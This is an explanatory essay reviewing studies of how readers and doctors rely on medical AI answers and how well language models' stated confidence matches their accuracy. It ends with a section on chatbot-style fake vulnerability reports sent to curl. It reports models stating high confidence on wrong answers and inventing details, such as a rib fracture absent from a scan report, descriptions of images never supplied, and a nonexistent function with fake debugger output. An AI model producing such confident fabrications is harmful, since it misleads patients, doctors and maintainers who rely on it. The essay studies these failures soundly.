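The fake reports also fooled people. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at a medical institute in India cited them in a paper that a peer-reviewed journal published and later retracted.

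## Whether lay readers and doctors notice wrong answers

Even when an answer's tone and references don't reveal its errors, readers might catch them because they know something about the subject, notice that two statements conflict, or look the answer up. Researchers have tested how often this happens by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

### Rating answers without knowing who wrote them

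In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions from the public. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate. The team then selected 30 answers from doctors, 30 AI answers the physicians had judged accurate and 30 they had judged less accurate.

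In the first experiment, 98 people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They were right about half the time, as they would have been by tossing a coin, and felt about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
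|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants slightly preferred the accurate AI answers, but they were poor at telling them apart from the less accurate ones. If half of a set of AI answers were less accurate and a reader discarded every answer that seemed invalid, about 48% of the remaining answers would still be less accurate.

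Some of those answers may have been reasonable, though. The physicians who sorted the AI answers knew that an AI had written them, and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as less accurate. Three of these physicians later graded the doctors' answers too and rated the AI's as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know which answers were the AI's, found no significant difference.

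People are much more sceptical of advice when they know it comes from an AI. Buhr, Blaikie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 patients at a German hospital for *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*. The patients' median confidence on a six-point scale was 2 for recommendations from a language model alone and 5 for a doctor's. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people rated identical advice as less reliable when its label mentioned AI. But people who distrust every AI answer equally can end up rejecting good advice.

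### How sure readers are and how sure the model is

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 Americans estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 academic or trivia questions, most of which required specialist knowledge. In the first experiment, participants read the model's answers with its usual explanations. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the model's token probabilities, which participants never saw.

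In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations and began each one with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the estimates for which the wording already matched.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (0 is perfect)** | | | |
| Model's token probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
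| Readers, usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (0.5 is chance)** | | | |
| Model's token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones using the models' usual explanations, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. The explanations did not convey how certain the models were. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

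Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain part of that. The team picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected its normal performance would therefore overestimate its accuracy on the selected questions. That expectation can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

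Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones had a median of 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Across the three models, readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies. This supports Steyvers and Peters's inference that an answer's length can sway non-experts.

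Matched wording helped, but probably less than the table suggests, because the team chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 rather than 0.69.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, though a patient in the same position could ask a doctor.

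### What "I'm not sure" changes

Small differences in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers that began "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The study used a simulated trivia task without real model answers, so participants had little besides the wording to judge by.

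Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on full answers to medical questions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, recorded in July 2023, half of them wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added an expression of doubt to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

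| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

The group without AI did best, probably because they looked things up. They based 93% of their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that contained no expressions of uncertainty. Participants who saw AI answers said they used the linked sources about two-thirds of the time, but they clicked a link only about a third of the time. One explained that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it.

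Only first-person doubt produced a statistically significant improvement over the plain AI answers. Kim and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that people engage more with first-person messages. But first-person and impersonal doubt did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, impersonal doubt had the larger effect, reducing agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person doubt reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

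First-person wording seems to have made people more wary of the system as a whole. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, 43.6% of the first-person group's answers were still right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group. In their explanations, participants who read "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who read "It's not clear" more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less keen to use the system again.

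The team added phrases expressing doubt at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more cautious, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. With a more accurate system, they would mostly cast doubt on right answers, a weakness that medical disclaimers share.

### Doctors and medical students

In one direct comparison, doctors were better than laypeople at catching medical errors, as one would expect. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with help from an AI (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*). Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or an explanation written by a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations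 in Clinical Diagnosis*).

The written explanations had the largest effects on laypeople. They raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong diagnosis. But physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially when it came with a written explanation.

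Another trial found that wrong advice could mislead physicians trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the team planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

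Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3% and put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, but the advice was flawed in only three of their six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

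The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Good advice may account for some of the 90.5%. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, only that flawed advice could still mislead trained physicians.

Experts can follow wrong suggestions even without a fluent explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were only categories on a standard scale, so polished writing can't be the only reason people accept wrong advice.

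The same willingness to accept advice can be very useful. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German medical students three cases of rheumatic disease. Half used websites and other ordinary resources. The other half did the same, then consulted ChatGPT-4o and answered again. The students with ChatGPT gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. They also did slightly better than the model alone, which scored 71.6%.

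Most of the harm came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with four months of rheumatoid arthritis symptoms. The share of the 34 students who diagnosed her correctly fell from 73.5% before using ChatGPT to 52.9% afterwards. The model was right only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. The number of students who chose that disease rose from one to 13. Two students asked the model about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis.

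The trial's totals imply that students ended with the right diagnosis in 65 of the 73 instances when the model was right, and in 14 of the 29 when it was wrong. Roemer and colleagues give an overreliance rate of 8 in 29, lower than the 15 in 29 these totals imply. They may have counted only students who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Using the model also made students' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Before they used it, students who felt more confident were more likely to be right. Afterwards, their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10, but higher confidence no longer predicted a correct diagnosis. Average confidence was still close to average accuracy, though.

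Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access missed most of the possible benefit.

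### When trusting a model pays off

Whether trust helps depends on how often the model is right and on how well the reader would do alone. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw plain AI answers were right 88.5% of the time when the AI was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. People without AI scored 77.9% and 64.7% on the same two sets of questions. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. If those rates stayed the same for a model of any accuracy, people's expected accuracy would be:

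with the model: 0.885a + 0.330(1 − a)

without the model: 0.779a + 0.647(1 − a)

Access to the model adds about 11 percentage points on questions it gets right and costs about 32 on questions it gets wrong. It therefore has to be right about three times as often as it is wrong before people benefit, which means *a* must be above 0.75. Someone who trusted selectively would keep the benefit of the right answers and do as well as they would have alone on the rest:

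with selective trust: 0.885a + 0.647(1 − a)

| Model's accuracy | Reader without the model | Reader with the model | Reader with perfect selective trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 61% | 77% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| 95% | 77% | 86% | 87% |

The model in the rheumatology trial was right slightly less than 75% of the time, but it helped the students a great deal because they could rarely solve some of the cases alone. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, none of the students without ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 85.3% of those with it. Most students already knew the answer for the 20-year-old with rheumatoid arthritis, so a wrong answer from the model could mislead more of them.

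At 95% accuracy, perfect selective trust improves the average by less than two points. This may understate the value of checking every answer, because the average gives equal weight to a missed emergency and a trivial mistake. Assuming constant rates is probably optimistic, because people who mostly see right answers may check less.

### What selective trust requires

To trust selectively, a reader needs an easily understood signal that differs between right and wrong answers, and something better to fall back on when the signal suggests an answer is wrong. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording provided a fairly good signal, but participants had nothing to fall back on. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could search the web, but the expressions of doubt were random. The two students who asked about the age limit had already made a correct diagnosis of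 their own and knew enough to ask a question that exposed the error.

Forming an opinion first may help, since physicians in the dermatology study deferred less when they did. This would be less useful to a patient who has no idea what is wrong.

An interface could also signal how reliable an answer is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval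 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence so far that a visible warning can help doctors judge a model's advice. However, the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, so the light could turn green on a wrong answer.

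## How well stated confidence matches accuracy on medical questions

The warning light in the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues relied on ratings from three other language models. Asking the model that wrote the answer how sure it is would be cheaper. Researchers have done this with dozens of models, mostly on exam questions. Confidence ratings from recent models are much better than those from models of 2023 and 2024, but using them to catch errors would still miss many.

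### Six models on 2,000 exam questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 randomly chosen questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams. Each model explained its reasoning and chose an option. The researchers then showed it the question and its own answer again and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

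| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 99.8%, so if it was overconfident at every level, it must have given nearly all its answers a confidence score at or close to 100. Such uniform scores would not help a reader identify the tenth of its answers that were wrong.

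Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident and least accurate. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in the training text and that its questions may have clearer answers. They didn't test either idea or check whether the preventive medicine questions were harder.

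Some of the error in these figures is due to chance. A model that states 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score on a given 100 questions will typically differ from 90 by two or three, which gives an ECE of about 0.024. This ECE is larger when the answers are spread over several confidence levels. The 0.041 for skin is therefore not far from what a perfectly calibrated model might get, while the 0.141 for preventive medicine is well above it.

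The scores may also partly reflect how well each model handled the instruction, which was to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where the highest number meant the least uncertainty.

### What an ECE of 0.10 means

Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This doesn't follow, because ECE counts too little confidence as an error just as it counts too much. Each of these hypothetical models states the same confidence on every answer, and each has an ECE of 0.10:

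| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | 10%, all stated with certainty |
| 60% | 50% | 50%, none stated with high confidence |

The first model gets only one answer in twenty wrong. The claim about one in ten is partly right for a model that is overconfident throughout. Such a model's accuracy is ten points below its average confidence, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, its accuracy can't exceed 90%. At least one answer in ten is therefore wrong, but the wrong answers needn't be confident ones, as the third model shows.

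In the real results, too, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 had almost identical ECEs, but GPT-5-nano got 15.4% of the questions wrong and Gemini got 9.6% wrong.

Boie and colleagues also suggest that a model that flags its own uncertainty may be preferable to a more accurate one that makes overconfident errors. That is plausible, but a model can have a low ECE without flagging any uncertainty, and their main results don't include a measure of discrimination such as AUC.

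### Two studies of older models

Two studies published in 2025 did look at discrimination, and found very little in the models' stated confidence.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. On average, they put 76.1% on their answer when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

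Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 averaged 82% confidence and got 49% of the questions right. GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence and got 74% right, so it was underconfident by 11 points. Its confidence was still only about five points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which is too small a difference to be much use to a doctor.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about 2,500 questions from the American medical licensing exam. They compared the confidence each model stated, from 0 to 100, with the token probability of the answer letter it chose. Nearly all the stated scores were multiples of five above 80.

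| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o was right on 89% of the questions, so 1,000 answers would include about 110 errors. A doctor who reviewed every answer whose stated confidence fell below the best cut-off would check about 380 answers and catch 81 of the errors. With token probability, the doctor would check about 280 and catch 96. The researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on these same questions, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

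*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this study, among others, for the claim that neither a model's stated confidence nor its token probabilities are a good guide to whether its answer is right. The study's results for stated confidence support that claim, but the AUC of 0.87 for token probabilities contradicts it. *OmniMed-Jev* attributes the problem to the later stages of training, which it says raise accuracy but also inflate confidence. If that is right, those stages distorted the token probabilities less than the stated confidence.

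The two studies also report different confidence levels for the same models. GPT-4o averaged 63% when it had to divide 100% among the options, but typically stated 90 or more when it gave a single score. It was more accurate on Bentegeac's questions, but only by about 15 points, so much of the gap in confidence probably comes from how the researchers asked. Dividing up 100% makes a model account for the chance that another option is right, which a single score doesn't require.

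### Questions without a right answer

Doctors sometimes have to recognise that a question can't be answered as it stands. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this, using a question set called MetaMedQA in which some questions lack the right option and others don't give enough information. Models often failed to identify these questions, and the researchers concluded that models lack the "metacognition", or awareness of their own knowledge, that reliable medical reasoning requires.

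*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with one small older model and one much stronger recent one:

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Noticed that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Noticed that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

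GPT-5.5's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than GPT-4o's did in Bentegeac's study, and nearly as well as GPT-4o's token probabilities. The two models answered different questions, and this separation tends to improve with accuracy, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of progress. Still, it is now too strong to say that the best models lack this ability.

GPT-5.5 failed to identify almost half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence remained high on the answers it got wrong. Patients' questions are often unanswerable in the same way, because they leave out information a doctor would need.

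### Hard questions and rare cases

Michael and colleagues found that language models show the hard-easy effect, in which they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is a reason to expect the worst confidence scores on the hardest medical cases, although none of the study's question sets was medical. When models guessed a person's age at death, widening the allowed margin of error from one year to 20 raised their actual chance of being right from 9.6% to 92.0%, but their stated confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

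A straight line through those two results gives

confidence = 28.8 + 0.56 × accuracy

Confidence and accuracy are equal at about 66% on this line. The models are overconfident on anything harder and underconfident on anything easier. The crossing point will differ between subjects (GPT-5.5 was overconfident on MetaMedQA even at 85% accuracy), but the pattern appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

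Michael and colleagues think the cause is mostly statistical. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will stay closer to the middle than accuracy does, even without vanity. People show the same pattern. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026), a report for the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals reading difficult X-rays were right about 37% of the time and about 80% confident.

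Overconfidence grows much more slowly with task difficulty in models that reason before answering. Michael and colleagues calculated this growth on a scale where 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996.

An overall calibration score can hide what happens on rare diseases. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which 950 concern common conditions and 50 concern rare ones. A model states 95% on the common ones and gets 96% right. It states 85% on the rare ones and gets half of them right. Its ECE is

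0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.027

which is better than any model managed in Boie's study. A patient with a rare disease would nonetheless see "85% sure" on an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient is taking a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. In another, the right first step with an apparently unconscious patient is to try to wake them. About half the questions included an option to ask for more information.

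Five doctors averaged 66% on these questions, and the four best models scored between 48% and 52%. The team measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and checking how often a model gave the same answer. All the leading models were overconfident by this measure, and the smaller models were more so. DeepSeek-R1 usually answered consistently even on the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, with 45% consistently right and 40% consistently wrong.

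These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well answer the trick questions correctly. The questions are also deliberately unusual, but patients and doctors would most want a second opinion on unusual cases. Even when a model gives the same answer 15 times, it may only be repeating the familiar pattern.

### Explaining radiology reports to patients

Many patients can now read their scan reports online before they speak to a doctor. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about 200 reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o wrote ten patient-style questions about each report. The models answered in free text and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers, and its grades matched those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a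 sample of 1,200.

The models were 98.1% accurate when explaining terms and 82.3% accurate when the patient asked how certain the diagnosis was. Some errors were alarming. For example, one model learned that a patient was 87 and then described a rib fracture that the report didn't mention.

Confidence barely tracked accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. Grok 4 rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 on 84%. Results from Shin and colleagues imply that about 97% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and over 99% of the other two models' answers, had a confidence score of at least 8. Because nearly every answer scored that high, the figure they stress, that 88.4% of the most serious errors also scored 8 or more, means little by itself.

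A low score from Claude was a useful warning. Claude scored roughly 140 of its 4,000 answers below 8, and 10 of those (about 7%) were serious errors, compared with 0.65% of all its answers. A patient who saw a 6 would have had good reason to call the doctor. But a high score did not guarantee safety, since the other 16 of Claude's 26 serious errors scored 8 or higher.

### Reading medical images

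Models do worse when they have to interpret the image themselves. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about X-rays and other scans. They measured confidence mainly by sampling 20 answers and checking how often the answers agreed. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, averaged 94% confidence and 61% accuracy.

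Stated confidence may fail to match accuracy partly because models can answer questions about images without using the images. In *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, Tangermann describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that they never supplied. All three confidently described visual details. The team also reached the top rank on a standard chest X-ray test with a model that was given no X-rays, apparently because the wording of the questions contained enough clues to the answers. If a model's confidence comes from the wording, it can't show that the model has misread the scan.

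RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India, includes the most recent models in any of these studies. In the first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025), radiologists got 83% of cases right and the best model about 30%. The new version has 200 cases and covers 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A confident answer gains full points if it is right and loses as many if it is wrong.

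The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy. So the best models trailed the experts mostly because they were confidently wrong more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a human. Open models and those built for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

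This scoring punishes reckless guessing, but it isn't a fine test of calibration. If a confident answer gains or loses *s* points and is right with probability *p*, it earns on average

s × p − s × (1 − p) = s × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, and it grows with *s*. A model that is 55% sure would therefore score best by claiming full confidence, assuming that gains and losses are equal at every level.

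There appear to be no published medical calibration results yet for the models released in autumn 2026.

### What makes confidence scores better

Larger models are sometimes better calibrated. In Boie's study, GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions, and Bentegeac's study also found better calibration in the bigger models. Size made no consistent difference among the image models in Byun's study. Changing the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or warning it about penalties for errors, didn't reliably improve the image models' calibration either.

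Correcting the scores afterwards works better, at least for calibration. If a model says 95% and is right 70% of the time, a program can learn to display 70%. One common method, Platt scaling, passes each score *s* through a curve whose two constants, *a* and *b*, it fits to questions with known answers:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

With this method, Byun and colleagues cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed options and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. But when *a* is positive, the curve always rises, so the correction keeps answers in the same order of confidence and AUC doesn't change. For InternVL3-8B, AUC on fixed-option questions was 0.522 before and after, hardly better than chance. The corrected scores closely match how often the model is wrong, but they barely help anyone find the wrong answers.

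The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. A curve fitted to dermatology questions would probably leave a model overconfident in preventive medicine, and the hard-easy effect suggests that a curve fitted to common conditions would leave it overconfident about rare ones.

Improving the ranking requires new information. Byun and colleagues altered the image to measure how much the model's answer depended on it. Adding this measurement raised AUC by about 5 points on average and about 7 on open-ended questions.

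Developers can also train a model to state better confidence. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, had a model answer each image question ten times, sometimes with a black rectangle in place of the image. They used the share of right answers as the target for its confidence. The training penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the average penalty for stating confidence *c* is

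p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The results for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, were as follows:

| Test set | Accuracy after training | ECE before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
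| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On the kind of question it had trained on, the model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its ECE got slightly worse. On the hardest set, its ECE improved greatly because its confidence fell on all its answers, but its confidence still didn't separate the quarter that were right from the rest. None of the other methods that Senoglu and colleagues tried did better on that set.

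### From multiple choice to conversation

Almost all the encouraging numbers come from multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence clearly refers to the chance that it picked the right answer out of four or five. A chatbot's reply to a patient might include a likely cause, two alternatives, a dose and advice on when to see a doctor. If the reply makes five claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so it would be misleading to describe the whole reply as "95% sure".

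Fixed answer options also limit how wrong a model can be. Byun and colleagues found larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions. Shin's results suggest the same, since confidence was nearly useless for free-text answers, although those models were older than GPT-5.5 and the task was different.

Token probability did very well in Bentegeac's study, but it is harder to use when a model gives a free-form answer or reasons before answering. Bentegeac and colleagues also had to leave out Claude and Gemini because token probabilities were not available for either at the time.

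Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores were a poor predictor of how well people did with its help, and its stated confidence is probably a poor predictor too. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on complete cases would be overconfident when patients leave out important symptoms, unless it allowed for the missing information.

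## False vulnerability reports at curl and non-working tests for React2Shell

Checking a medical answer can take a specialist, a blood test or months of waiting. A claim about software is usually easier to check, because someone can run the program. Even so, fluent but mistaken claims about computer security led to two opposite kinds of error in 2025. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, spent hours investigating flaws that did not exist. When a severe flaw called React2Shell became public in software that runs websites, people published tests that could not detect it, so a company could test a vulnerable server and conclude that it was safe.

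A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have CVE numbers. A proof of concept is code meant to show that an attacker can exploit a vulnerability. Defenders also use such code to test their own systems.

### An invented crash

Daniel Stenberg began work on curl almost thirty years ago and is still its lead developer. In a February 2026 talk, he estimated that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain up to 30 billion copies of it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). For years the project paid for reports of real vulnerabilities, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*).

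On 4 May 2025 the curl project received a report about HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), read like the work of a professional security tester, with numbered sections on setting up the test, running the attack, analysing the crash and defending against it. It rated the risk as high and included output from a debugger (a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails) in which curl crashed inside a named function.

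That function did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said in his talk that he was a little inexperienced with such reports at the time and wasted far too much time on this one.

The function's name was plausible, though, because it started with the name of a real library that curl can use and ended with a description of a sensible task. Like a made-up medical reference, it followed a familiar pattern but referred to nothing real. Models have also invented software package names this way.

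The public copy of the report contains a few signs of carelessness. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", the line for the author's name is blank, and the summary of the impact is just the number 1. A busy human tester might make similar slips when reporting a real flaw, so these slips would not have justified ignoring the report.

### Seconds to write, hours to refute

Anyone can use a chatbot to produce a serious-sounding report of a security problem in curl within seconds, and sending it to the project takes little longer. Refuting it is slow because a vulnerability report is a claim that *some* input makes the program misbehave. One working example proves the claim, but a maintainer who fails to reproduce the problem may have used a different version, operating system or setting. Searching for the function named in the HTTP/3 report would quickly have raised doubts, but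 it would not have ruled out a real flaw that the reporter had described badly.

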